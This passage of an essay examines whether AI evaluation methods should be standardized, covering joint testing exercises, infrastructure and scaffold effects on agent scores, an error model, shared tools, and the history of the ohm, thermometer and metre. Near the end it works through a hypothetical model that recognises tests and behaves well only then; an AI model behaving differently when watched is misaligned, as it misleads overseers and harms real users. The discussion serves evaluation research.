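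Common methods would have helped in both cases. On GSM8K, the three teams had already agreed on the broad method, and they found the remaining differences by sharing their code. A reporting rule could reveal such differences too. On SQuAD2.0, only a procedural rule would have made the scores agree, by favoring one purpose over the other.

The second exercise, in early 2025, compared languages instead of teams. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* (2025) reports that members translated 6,000 prompts to test two models in ten languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), lists nine participating institutes and government bodies and includes the translation and annotation guidelines. Members then changed their methods for the third exercise, using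 two AI graders instead of one and keeping the graders' marks off the main sheet so that the marks would not influence the human annotators filling it in.

### Agents depend on the computer as well

An AI agent's score depends partly on the machine it works on, because the agent writes, installs and runs software there, whereas a multiple-choice test needs only the model's answer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much the machine affects the score.

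Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, lists a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic followed these recommendations, but its scores still did not match those on the official leaderboard. Its system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its allocation, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns. Both followed the same written specification, which did not cover how to enforce the limits.

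Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six levels of resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Moving from strict limits to three times the recommended resources cut the share of tasks that failed for infrastructure reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the model's score did not change by more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than the failures fell, and with no limits the score was 6 points higher than under strict limits. The agent could install large packages and run programs that need a lot of memory, which tight limits had ruled out, so the test was measuring something different. In a smaller experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

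The scaffold, the software that runs an agent and supplies its instructions and tools, matters more. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold alone shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some other differences are outside the evaluator's control. When Epoch ran open models through several commercial hosting services, some services cut answers off early or returned nothing, and every model's scores differed between services. The developer MiniMax reports that its model's score on one agent benchmark differs by 23 points depending on which programming interface the evaluator uses.

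Scores also vary randomly between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the evaluator used. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

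### What a common method cancels

These examples mix two kinds of error, and a common method removes only one of them. Suppose that

score = true level + b + g

The true level is the average score a model would get across all the reasonable ways of running a test. The method effect, b, is the amount a method adds to or subtracts from every model's score. The method-by-model effect, g, is the additional gain or loss for one model. If a longer time limit raises one model's score by 7 points and another's by 1, then b is 4, and g is +3 for the first model and −3 for the second.

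Suppose a test method shifts every model's score by the same amount, b, and shifts each model's score by a further amount, g, that differs from model to model. For illustration, let b have a standard deviation of 6 points and g one of 4, so their variances are 36 and 16. Assume all the effects are independent, and ignore random noise. If two laboratories test two models by different methods, each score contains its own b and g, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 2 × (36 + 16) = 104 and a typical error of √104, or about 10.2 points. If they use the same method, both scores contain the same b, which cancels, leaving a variance of 2 × 16 = 32 and a typical error of about 5.7 points. Testing both models by the same four methods and averaging the results divides that variance by 4, which reduces the typical error to about 2.8 points.

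The last column below assumes that one model is truly 5 points better and that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Arrangement | Typical error in the difference | Chance of ranking the worse model first |
|---|---|---|
| One method per model, not shared | 10.2 points | 31% |
| One common method | 5.7 points | 19% |
| Four methods per model, not shared | 5.1 points | 16% |
| Four common methods | 2.8 points | 4% |

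Repeating a method does not reduce g. A scaffold that happens to suit one of the models will suit it equally on every run, so extra runs reduce only the random noise that this calculation leaves out. The results can therefore become very stable even though the measured difference between the models is wrong.

On these numbers, four methods that the laboratories don't share give a smaller error than one method that they do share. This holds whenever the standard deviation of b is less than about 1.7 times that of g. If b were 10 and g were 2, one common method would give an error of 2.8 points and four unshared ones 7.2. The argument for a single standard method is therefore strongest where methods shift all models about equally. Where they don't, evaluators need several methods, and a field that settles on one, as parts of psychiatry did with a single scale, can no longer average g away.

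Hugging Face's 2023 MMLU scores for eight models allow a rough check on these sizes. HELM's scores averaged only 2.5 points higher than the EleutherAI harness's, but the gap ranged from +14.9 points for LLaMA-65B to −7.7 for GPT-NeoX-20B, with a standard deviation of 9.2. Each gap contains two values of g, so g itself would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 (9.2 ÷ √2), larger than the 4 assumed above. The average shift is too small to distinguish from zero. If everyone had used the harness, they would all have ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B. By contrast, HELM and the original program differed by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Eight models are a small sample, and three of them scored close to guessing, but the results show that g can be the main problem.

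More recent evidence comes from the network's third exercise, on AI agents, in 2025. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two sets of hacking problems. The teams began with a common baseline of ten attempts per problem, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature clearly reduced one model's success but had no clear effect on the other's, which is a method-by-model effect. A probable cause is that the two models had different settings for ruling out unlikely words. A rule that fixed only the temperature would not have removed that difference.

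Other changes mattered less than supporters of strict protocols might expect. In the team's statistical model, changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the same basic prompt, the two models solved roughly 68% and 57% of problems in InterCode but only 11% and 8% in the harder Cybench. The confidence intervals were wide, and with only two models the exercise gives little evidence of how large g usually is.

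The other half of the exercise shows that evaluators can share a procedure and still disagree about scoring. It tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and human annotators disagreed about some cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The teams concluded that they should settle such cases in advance. This would make the scores more reproducible, but it would also mean deciding what counts as "safe". Using AI graders did not solve the problem. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the two graders' average disagreement with human annotators at about 23% and 28%.

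The error model also defines the "true level" only as what the various methods agree on, so neither using a common method nor averaging four methods will correct for leaked answers.

### Software and results that teams can share

Inspect, a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most direct attempt to provide shared infrastructure. It gives evaluators one interface to models from many companies and a standard format for data such as messages and tool calls. This saves more work as more people use it. Ten benchmarks and eight model providers could need 80 separate connections if each pair required its own code. With a common interface, each benchmark and each provider connects once, for a total of 18 connections.

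In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) call this quality "portability". They hope it will spread knowledge, save governments and outside evaluators money, and help smaller firms bear the cost of regulation. Their suggested starting points are Inspect and two tools from METR, one for describing tasks in a common format and one for running them. In a small example of portability, teams in the third joint exercise ran a version of Cybench that the American AI centre had built, although the United States did not take part.

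A method can change even when the framework stays the same. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified on the Inspect framework, and in February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly, and that Epoch therefore retested the most important models and removed older results from its default chart.

Every Eval Ever standardizes the results and leaves the method alone. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format for recording an evaluation, together with a public database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks and draws on 31 earlier formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains how it works. Each record has four blocks:

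- who produced the result, and how;
- which model they tested, and how they reached it;
- the settings they used;
- the score, and how to read it.

Contributors to the database can add a model's answer to each question. Converters automatically translate results from HELM, EleutherAI's harness, Inspect and several leaderboards. If two results for the same model conflict, the database keeps both.

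The team estimates that reproducing the collected results would cost up to $370,000, even without the most expensive kinds, such as tests of agents and repeated runs. How much anyone has saved depends on how many people would otherwise have run the same tests, which nobody has measured. One clear example of reuse outside the database is a METR study that asked software maintainers to judge AI-written fixes, which METR took from runs Epoch had already published. Reusing those runs covered part of the cost of this study of construct validity, which made the benchmark look worse.

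The format also shows how much information is missing. Developers disclosed the temperature for fewer than a quarter of the results, and only 2% of results include the platform on which the model ran. Given Epoch's findings about hosting services, leaving out the platform could hide real differences. Contributors may leave fields blank because the organisers would rather have an incomplete record than none. Readers can therefore use the format to see that two scores are not comparable, but recording scores in it doesn't make them comparable. Coverage is also uneven. Five companies produced 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, and the format only partly supports tests that involve images, human preferences or several agents.

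Free software does not make every institute equally able to run evaluations either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each institute's role in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute went from annotating answers to writing new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ever ran a model. Running one takes computing power, access and steady funding as well as a harness. This affects the science as well as fairness, because if a few institutes run all the tests, the others can add tasks and languages but cannot easily try a rival method.

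### Scrutiny, or an excuse not to think

Outsiders can check a published method. Anthropic began its study of computing resources because its results did not match a public leaderboard. Terminal-Bench then used Anthropic's approach to reset the resources for version 4.0, and its maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. An earlier update, announced in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026), had changed 28 tasks. Many of those corrections began with reports from users, and the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11. Several tasks that no model had solved proved solvable after the maintainers repaired them, so earlier scores had counted faults in the tasks as failures by the models.

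The MMLU case also went from a public discrepancy to an investigation and a repair. In the AI cases, somebody noticed that two numbers that should have matched did not, could inspect the code or the outputs, and could reach maintainers willing to change the test. Without a common method, nobody would have expected the numbers to match. Researchers in speech recognition, search and translation have worked on shared tasks for much longer.

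But a familiar method can also discourage people from checking it for flaws. One InterCode task tells the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file is really "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this mistake directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. They also searched the transcripts for signs of broken environments, such as missing files or failed connections, and found them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around these problems, but they probably made both models look less capable than they were, and by different amounts. The teams found the problems because they had set out to study the method. Someone who only wanted a score would have run the same tasks and received a reproducible number without noticing them.

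Scrutiny can also come late. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro only after recommending it. The audit had been possible since the benchmark was published, but no one carried it out until the benchmark was in wide use.

The record is also one-sided, because maintainers document successful repairs in blog posts and version notes, but no one records when an evaluator accepts a default setting without thinking. So the claim about rigor holds for benchmarks with active maintainers and public outputs, and there is little evidence for it elsewhere. A standard could require some of those conditions, for example by making evaluators publish transcripts or by naming someone who must respond to error reports.

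### The case for agreeing now

Supporters of early standards mostly argue that waiting has drawbacks because people already act on evaluation results. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardized testing tools. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, wants NIST's AI centre to publish some of its evaluations of the most advanced models, starting with subjects such as child safety and defence against biological threats. Taylor also wants government buyers to ask for evidence from those tests. The results should show what a system does reliably, where it fails, and how much remains unmeasured.

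One objection to publishing tests is that adversaries can learn what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers publish their algorithms and that people trust the resulting standards for this reason. The comparison supports publishing an evaluation's methods, but not its questions. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works because its security depends on a secret key, but a benchmark loses much of its value when models can learn the answers. An evaluator could still publish the prompts, budget and scoring rules while keeping the tasks private.

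Another proposal is for AI companies to agree on shared protocols for the public benchmarks they all report, and to retest current and older models in a joint report. Independent organisations would eventually take over the testing. At present, even the set of tasks can vary. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Companies could quickly agree on much of this, including which tasks to run, how many attempts to allow and how to treat crashes.

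They would find it harder to agree on a scaffold. Epoch AI considers a standard one usually good enough for comparing models, but thinks testers need leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Testers could report one result from the common setup and one from the developer's own. The first would cancel b, and a large gap between the two would be a sign that the common setup may not suit that model. This takes at least twice as many runs, and developers who knew the common setup would still have a reason to tune their models to it, which would add to g.

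Some supporters want a way to revise standards built in from the start. Paskov and colleagues propose an EU taskforce of independent researchers to maintain and update evaluation standards, and warn that rigid standards could hold back progress in evaluation. The International Network moved in steps, with its members running three joint exercises before they met companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025. NIST describes the consensus behind the February list as preliminary.

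## What the history of the ohm, the thermometer and the metre shows

Supporters of early standards can point to physics, where people agreed on units and instruments long before they understood what they were measuring. AI researchers have also compared evaluation to measurement in the sciences. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and complain that researchers often compare two systems without asking whether the benchmark is precise enough to tell them apart. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) calls for a new discipline of "model metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement). It likens AI evaluation to astronomy and microbiology in the early 17th century, when the people who studied stars or microbes also built the instruments.

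*Benchmarks as Microscopes* argues that general ability is too poorly defined to measure, and favours tests for narrow settings. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds parallels between AI measurement and both physical units and psychological testing, but argues that AI measurement still lacks the formal foundations of either. Neither paper simply calls for one common test. How far the history of physics supports early standardization depends on what the early physical standards fixed and how people discovered the errors in them.

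### The ohm: a shared unit that was about 1% wrong

Telegraph engineers in the 1850s needed to measure resistance, or how strongly a wire opposes an electric current, to check cable quality and locate faults. Each company kept its own length of wire as a standard (Jayson, 2015, *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*). British engineers counted resistance in miles of copper wire, the French in kilometres of iron wire and the Germans in miles of iron wire (IEEE Milestones Wiki, *Standardisation of the Ohm*). Several undersea cables failed in 1853 and 1854, and the first Atlantic cable, laid in 1858, worked for only a month. In *Units and Standards* (2020), the historian Bruce Hunt argues that accurate electrical knowledge could hardly spread beyond the room where it was produced until people shared a standard.

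In 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to choose a unit of electrical resistance. Its leading members included the physicists William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and James Clerk Maxwell and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. The committee chose an "absolute" unit, derived from the units of length, mass and time through the laws of electromagnetism. In that system resistance has the dimensions of a speed, and the committee set its unit at 10 million metres per second. It could instead have defined the unit by a convenient object, such as the column of mercury, one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section, that Werner von Siemens had proposed in 1860.

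The committee then had to find out which wires had that resistance. Jenkin spun a coil in the Earth's magnetic field to produce a current, and Maxwell recorded how far the current deflected a small magnet hanging at the coil's centre. In February 1865 the committee issued its standard coils and offered copies for £2 10s.

The coils were supposed to have a resistance of exactly one unit. Later physicists got different answers:

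| Year | Experimenters | Method | Resistance of the committee's coil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863–64 | The committee | Spinning coil | 1.000 |
| 1870 | Kohlrausch | Coil turned by hand, and a swinging magnet | 1.020 |
| 1873 | Lorenz | Spinning disc | 0.970 to 0.980 |
| 1876 | Rowland | Reversing the current in a neighbouring coil | 0.991 |
| 1881 | Rayleigh and Schuster | The committee's own spinning coil | 0.989 |
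| 1882 | Rayleigh and colleagues | A larger spinning coil | 0.9865 |

At first the new measurements only added to the confusion. Kohlrausch and Lorenz were off by about 2% in opposite directions, and another physicist, H. Weber, got results close to the committee's. Rowland, in *Research on the Absolute Unit of Electrical Resistance*, used a new method and also reexamined the committee's published data. He found that the committee's result depended on how fast the coil had turned, which should have made no difference. Extrapolating to zero speed gave 0.993.

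The physicist Lord Rayleigh then repaired the committee's apparatus and repeated the experiment with Arthur Schuster. In a paper reprinted in Rayleigh's *Scientific Papers* (1900), they traced most of the error to self-induction, a coil's tendency to oppose changes in its own current. At the higher speeds, the correction for self-induction was about 8% of the result, so a correction that was a tenth too small would shift the ohm by about 0.8%. Rayleigh found by experiment and calculation that the committee had underestimated the coil's self-induction. He also suspected that someone had swapped two dimensions of the coil, which would account for another 0.2%, but too much time had passed for him to be sure.

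Schuster estimated that random error alone gave the committee an even chance of being wrong by more than 0.1%. The actual error was more than ten times larger. The three institutes that tested Llama-3.1 405B similarly found that their own margins of error were too small.

### How sharing the coil helped people correct it

Physicists could find the error partly because they could tie their results to the same coils. Gustav Kirchhoff had measured the resistance of a wire in 1849 but kept no exact record of it in a standard, so Rowland considered the experiment only of historical interest. Lorenz had measured the resistance of mercury, and the table gives his result as a range, 0.970 to 0.980, because it was uncertain how many of the committee's units made one mercury unit. A direct comparison with the committee's coils would have removed that uncertainty.

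People could also correct the coil because the committee had defined the unit separately. If it had declared one coil to be the unit, that coil would have been right by definition. Once physicists knew the size of the error, they could correct old measurements with a single multiplication. Rayleigh and Eleanor Sidgwick's *On the specific resistance of mercury* put the committee's unit at 0.9865 of the intended one, so an engineer who had recorded 200 units could change this to 197.3 ohms without measuring the cable again.

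The error did little harm to telegraph engineers in the meantime. If a cable has a resistance of 10 units per mile and an engineer measures 1,200 units between the shore and a fault, the fault is 120 miles out. A standard coil that is 1% wrong makes both resistances wrong by the same proportion, so the calculated distance does not change. The error mattered more to physicists who wanted to relate electricity to heat and motion. Rowland noted that a smaller ohm brought the heat produced by a current into line with James Joule's measurements of the heat produced by friction.

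A flawed common test can also work for comparing two AI models if its errors affect both alike, but not for judging whether one model meets a pass mark.

Agreement and repair both took a long time. Jayson counts 15 different units of resistance in use in various countries in 1881, sixteen years after the committee began selling coils. The Paris Electrical Congress endorsed the absolute definition that year. *Establishment and Maintenance of the Electrical Units* (Silsbee, 1949) describes the later corrections. An international commission chose a mercury column 106 centimetres long to represent the ohm. A congress in Chicago lengthened it to 106.3 centimetres in 1893, and in 1948 laboratories abandoned the mercury standard for units based directly on the absolute definition. The error was about 1.3% in the original coils, 0.2% in the 106-centimetre column and 0.05% in the final mercury standard.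 Repair took about 15 years, measured from Rowland's published result in 1878 to the Chicago congress.

The Chicago congress also fixed too much by giving the ohm, the ampere and the volt separate physical standards, although Ohm's law determines any one of them from the other two. As measurements improved, the three standards stopped agreeing with the law. A 1908 London conference solved this by defining the volt from the other two. Two years later, a technical committee found that different designs of the apparatus for the ampere gave consistently different results. It postponed the full specification until further experiments, but still assigned common values to the national standards, and the system came into use in January 1911.

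Gooday gives standards less of the credit. He argues in *The Morals of Measurement* that trust was central to electrical measurement in this period, as people divided the work in increasingly complex ways.

### Temperature: choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Early thermometer makers had no theory comparable to the established laws of electromagnetism that the makers of the ohm could use, and at first they lacked even dependable fixed points. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts this history from *Inventing Temperature* (2004) by the philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured." The Genevan natural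 philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from some water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam gave a more dependable reference than the water itself, provided that experimenters controlled the pressure and used suitable vessels.

Two fixed points still do not settle the temperatures between them. Suppose someone fills one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks 0 and 100 on each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between them evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to figures in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book. To decide which is right, the experimenter needs to know how the volume of each liquid depends on temperature. But testing that requires measuring the temperature with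 a thermometer already known to be right.

De Luc tried to escape the circle by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. On his scale, water boiled at 80°, so equal amounts at 0° and 80° should have given a mixture at 40°. The mercury thermometer read 38.6°, the alcohol thermometer 33.7° and the water thermometer 19.2°, so he favoured mercury. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each additional degree. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a trusted thermometer. Pierre-Simon Laplace later argued for air thermometers using caloric theory, which treated heat as a material substance and which physicists eventually abandoned.

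In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other, so he compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
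| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled them with air at different densities and found that their readings agreed to within about 0.3°C, even near 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

Regnault's test is what an AI evaluator would call a reproducibility check. It can rule out an instrument but can't show that the instrument's readings are correct. At about 320°C, a thermometer containing a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than one containing air. Even if thermometers of each kind had agreed perfectly among themselves, Regnault could not have used his test to determine which kind to trust. The benchmark with the leaked science questions would also have passed a reproducibility check.

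### How a doubtful thermometer helped to build a better one

Regnault needed a mercury thermometer to find the temperature of the air in the narrow connecting tubes of his air thermometer, although his own results counted against mercury. This was reasonable because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers were accurate enough at moderate temperatures. Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Scientists provisionally accept an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original.

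Henry Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes, which nobody had shown. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple (a pair of metals that produces a voltage when heated), and all gave about −40°C. None of these instruments' readings could be fully justified on its own, but it was unlikely that they all had the same error.

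The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured very high temperatures by the shrinkage of clay, and agreement of this kind counted against his scale. Chang argues, in a passage quoted in NYU's slides, that the standards of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as his, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

Regnault chose the air thermometer for its consistency. The theory came later, when Thomson defined an absolute temperature that, according to NYU's slides, did not depend on any physical thermometer. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that Joule and Thomson then found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed closely with this absolute temperature in practice.

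The iteration continued in the 20th century. Measuring absolute temperature directly is slow and difficult, so in 1927 the General Conference on Weights and Measures adopted a practical scale. The scale assigned temperatures to a list of fixed points and specified instruments for measuring between them. Major revisions followed in 1948, 1968 and 1990.

| Scale | Silver freezes (°C) | Gold freezes (°C) | Water boils at standard pressure (°C) |
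|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 960.5 | 1063 | 100 |
| 1948 | 960.8 | 1063 | 100 |
| 1968 | 961.93 | 1064.43 | 100 |
| 1990 | 961.78 | 1064.18 | 99.974 |

Physicists adjusted the temperature scale because they had measured the metals' absolute temperatures more accurately. The 1968 revision raised the value assigned to gold's freezing point by 1.43 degrees, which was too much, and the 1990 revision lowered it by 0.25 degrees.

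The methods changed as well. An amendment in 1960 replaced melting ice as a fixed point with the triple point of water, the temperature at which ice, water and vapour can coexist. The 1968 scale lowered the coldest fixed point from about −183°C to −259°C. The 1990 scale stopped using boiling water as a fixed point and replaced the thermocouple with a platinum thermometer. Because each scale has a date, a reader can tell which scale a measurement used and convert the measurement to the current scale. AI evaluators may need statistical linking to do the same, because no general formula converts a score on one set of questions into a score on another.

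### The metre: an error nobody needed to correct

In 1791 the French Academy of Sciences set up a commission to measure the Earth, as Stephenson (2003) recounts in a review of a history of the survey. The metre was to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator. Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain began work in 1792 and spent seven years measuring an arc of just over 8 degrees of latitude, according to the Observatoire de Paris' *Le mètre*. A platinum bar based on their results became the standard in 1799.

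Invention & Technology's *The Mis-measure Of All Things* explains that the actual distance from pole to equator is about 10,002,000 metres, so the metre is about 0.2 millimetres too short. Errors in the surveyors' measured length account for less than 2% of the shortfall. Nearly all of it comes from irregularities in the Earth's gravity, which nobody at the time knew enough to correct for.

When later surveys revealed the error, officials kept the bar. Jayson sees this as an admission that people needed a reliable length and that its connection to the Earth was arbitrary. A platinum-iridium bar replaced the original in 1889, and a definition based on the wavelength of light from krypton replaced that in 1960. Since 1983, a metre has been the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The number is awkward because it preserves the length chosen in the 1790s. Rounding it to 300,000,000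 would have shortened the metre by about 0.7 millimetres and made existing rulers inaccurate.

The ohm was different because physicists relied on its connection to the other units. In each case, people agreed on a convention and also made a claim about the world:

| | A convention, which people can simply adopt | A claim, which can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Metre | This bar is one metre long | The bar is a ten-millionth of the distance from pole to equator |
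| Ohm | One ohm is 10 million metres per second | This coil has a resistance of one ohm |
| Temperature | On the 1927 scale, gold freezes at 1063°C | Gold's absolute temperature at freezing matches that figure |
| AI evaluation | The "science score" is the share of these 500 questions a model answers correctly | The science score measures scientific ability |

A committee can settle the conventions by vote as early as it likes, but the claims need evidence. The metre survived a false claim about the size of the Earth because people used it to compare lengths, and a carpenter could do that whatever the Earth's size. People rarely use AI scores this way. A company choosing a model for its chemists wants to know what the model can do in a laboratory, and cares about those 500 questions only as evidence of that.

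The history of the metre therefore supports agreeing early on definitions, names and numbered versions of a question set, but not declaring that one question set measures scientific ability.

### Conditions that AI evaluation would have to meet

Resistance appears in many physical laws, so others could detect an error in the committee's ohm. A current I flowing through a resistance R for a time t produces heat equal to I²Rt. If the value of R is 1% too high, the calculated heat is also 1% too high, and someone can find the discrepancy by measuring the heat with a thermometer and a tank of water.

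AI evaluation has no comparable law connecting a rise in a benchmark score from 80% to 85% with a definite change in anything else. Researchers have found regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it predicts text, but these do not predict how useful the model will be to a chemist. NIST's statistical models infer a model's ability and the questions' difficulty from the same answers, so they can't detect on their own that the questions measure the wrong thing.

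Physicists measured the ohm with a spinning coil, a spinning disc and a reversed current. These methods are vulnerable to different mistakes, so agreement among them was evidence that the result was right. When they disagreed, physicists could use theory to identify likely sources of error. Rowland noticed that Kohlrausch's method depended on the fourth power of a coil's radius, and that the coil's thick wire made the radius hard to determine. An error of half a millimetre in the radius would change the result by 1.4%, enough to explain most of the difference between Kohlrausch's result and the committee's.

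AI evaluators have independent methods too, but the results often don't converge, and nobody has a theory that explains why. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many fixes that passed the automated tests. How heavily untidy code should count against a fix depends on what the evaluator means by coding ability. The results of sycophancy tests are even further from converging.

**Users were free to check the ohm.** Anyone could buy a coil for £2 10s, and Rayleigh could reuse the original apparatus. The committee's records were less helpful. Rowland found probable errors in its published table and regretted that it had never published the details of the experiments. Rayleigh could not work out why the committee had used one of its numbers.

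Public AI benchmarks do better than the committee here. A researcher can download a harness in minutes, and outsiders' complaints have led maintainers to repair MMLU's scoring and Terminal-Bench's tasks. But publishing a benchmark's questions, which allows the most thorough checking, also lets models learn them. Physicists did not face this trade-off, because publishing the design of a resistance coil did not change the measured resistance of other wires.

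**An object that does not change in response to measurement.** Measuring a wire affects it slightly. Rayleigh calculated that a minute of current from the battery could heat the coil enough to raise its resistance by about one part in 30,000. This effect was far smaller than the error he was looking for, and he knew the law governing it. Standards can also drift with age. Jayson reports that metrologists compared the 1889 kilogram with its copies and found a relative drift of about five parts in 100 million.

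AI models can change in response to a test in two ways. A developer may train a model on the test material, deliberately or by accident. The model's score then rises more than its ability does, as happened with the leaked science questions. New questions can expose this problem, but using them means replacing part of the standard.

Models may also recognise a test while taking it, from an artificial scenario or familiar wording, and a model that behaves well because it appears to be under test may behave differently with real users. New questions don't help if they still look like test questions. Suppose model A behaves badly in 10% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it recognises tests regardless of their content, it will behave badly in only 2% of them. Model B behaves badly in 4% of real conversations and never recognises a test, so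 its measured rate is also 4%. A's measured rate is half of B's, although its real rate is two and a half times as high.

Every laboratory that ran this test would get the same misleading result, so neither Regnault's comparison nor a strict common procedure would reveal the problem. Evaluators would need evidence from outside the test, such as records of how the models treat real users.

### Standards that came before the laws

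A supporter of the analogy can reply that these conditions describe physics after it had succeeded. In 1776 there was no established law connecting a thermometer's reading with temperature, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed, and nobody had a sound theory of heat. If the Royal Society had waited until these questions were settled, it would have lacked the measurements that helped to settle them. Joule and Thomson could connect absolute temperature with real instruments because experimenters had spent decades improving thermometers they could not fully justify. On this view, common standards help to create lawful relations and convergence, so requiring those first makes little sense.

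AI tests may already agree about as well as early thermometers did. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers gave very different readings halfway up the scale, but they all rose with the temperature, and that was enough for thermometry to begin. Almost any reasonable benchmark would rank a leading model from 2026 above one from 2020. The disagreements are mostly about models closer in ability, such as Falcon-40B and LLaMA-65B, whose order depended on the scoring program.

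Evaluators can also create some of the stability that AI lacks. The closest equivalent of a standard coil may be a frozen model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Every laboratory can test the same model, and one that gets an unusual score can look for a fault in its own setup. The American, British and Singaporean institutes effectively did this with Llama-3.1 405B when they traced most of the gap between their scores to differences in setup. Keeping some questions secret can deal with part of the training problem, just as controlling the pressure and the vessel made steam a usable fixed point.

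This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of validity before evaluators share any procedure, but a weaker defence of a single official test. Two laboratories can use a frozen model to check that they run a test in the same way, but the model will recognise the test equally well in both, which could distort both results without making them disagree. Epistemic iteration also depends on errors showing up as disagreements, which requires people to keep using several kinds of instrument. Rowland's different method helped to expose the error in the ohm, and Regnault could give up mercury at high temperatures because he had air thermometers to use instead.

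## How a fixed method can hold a science back

Physicists could correct the ohm and the thermometer partly because they kept several kinds of instrument in use. Critics of early standards fear that an official AI evaluation would push its rivals aside before researchers had learned much from them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers have not settled what the construct is or how to measure it.
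2. Official status leads most people to use a single method.
3. Once most people use a single method, its rivals lose money and attention, and its own flaws become harder to see.
4. By the time someone demonstrates a flaw, changing the method is costly.

The critics' argument depends on all four. If researchers had agreed on what to measure, a committee would probably choose a good method, and if methods were easy to change, a bad choice would do little lasting harm.

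### What supporters can say in reply

Bean and colleagues found that almost half of benchmark designers' definitions of their constructs are contested. Supporters of early standardization can answer that full agreement may never arrive. Psychologists still argue about what intelligence is, more than a century after the first intelligence tests, and they would have learned less if they had refused to test anyone until they agreed. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands consensus first, but it doesn't help a committee that has to write one of two disputed definitions of "deception" into a test.

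Fields also settle on a single method without an official body choosing it. Developers made MMLU and SWE-bench Verified popular by reporting scores on them, and machine-translation researchers kept using a metric called BLEU long after they knew its faults. A committee might well choose more carefully than people following fashion, but users can drop an unofficial method more easily. OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without asking anyone's permission, whereas a developer required by law to report a score has to keep reporting it even if the test turns out to be bad.

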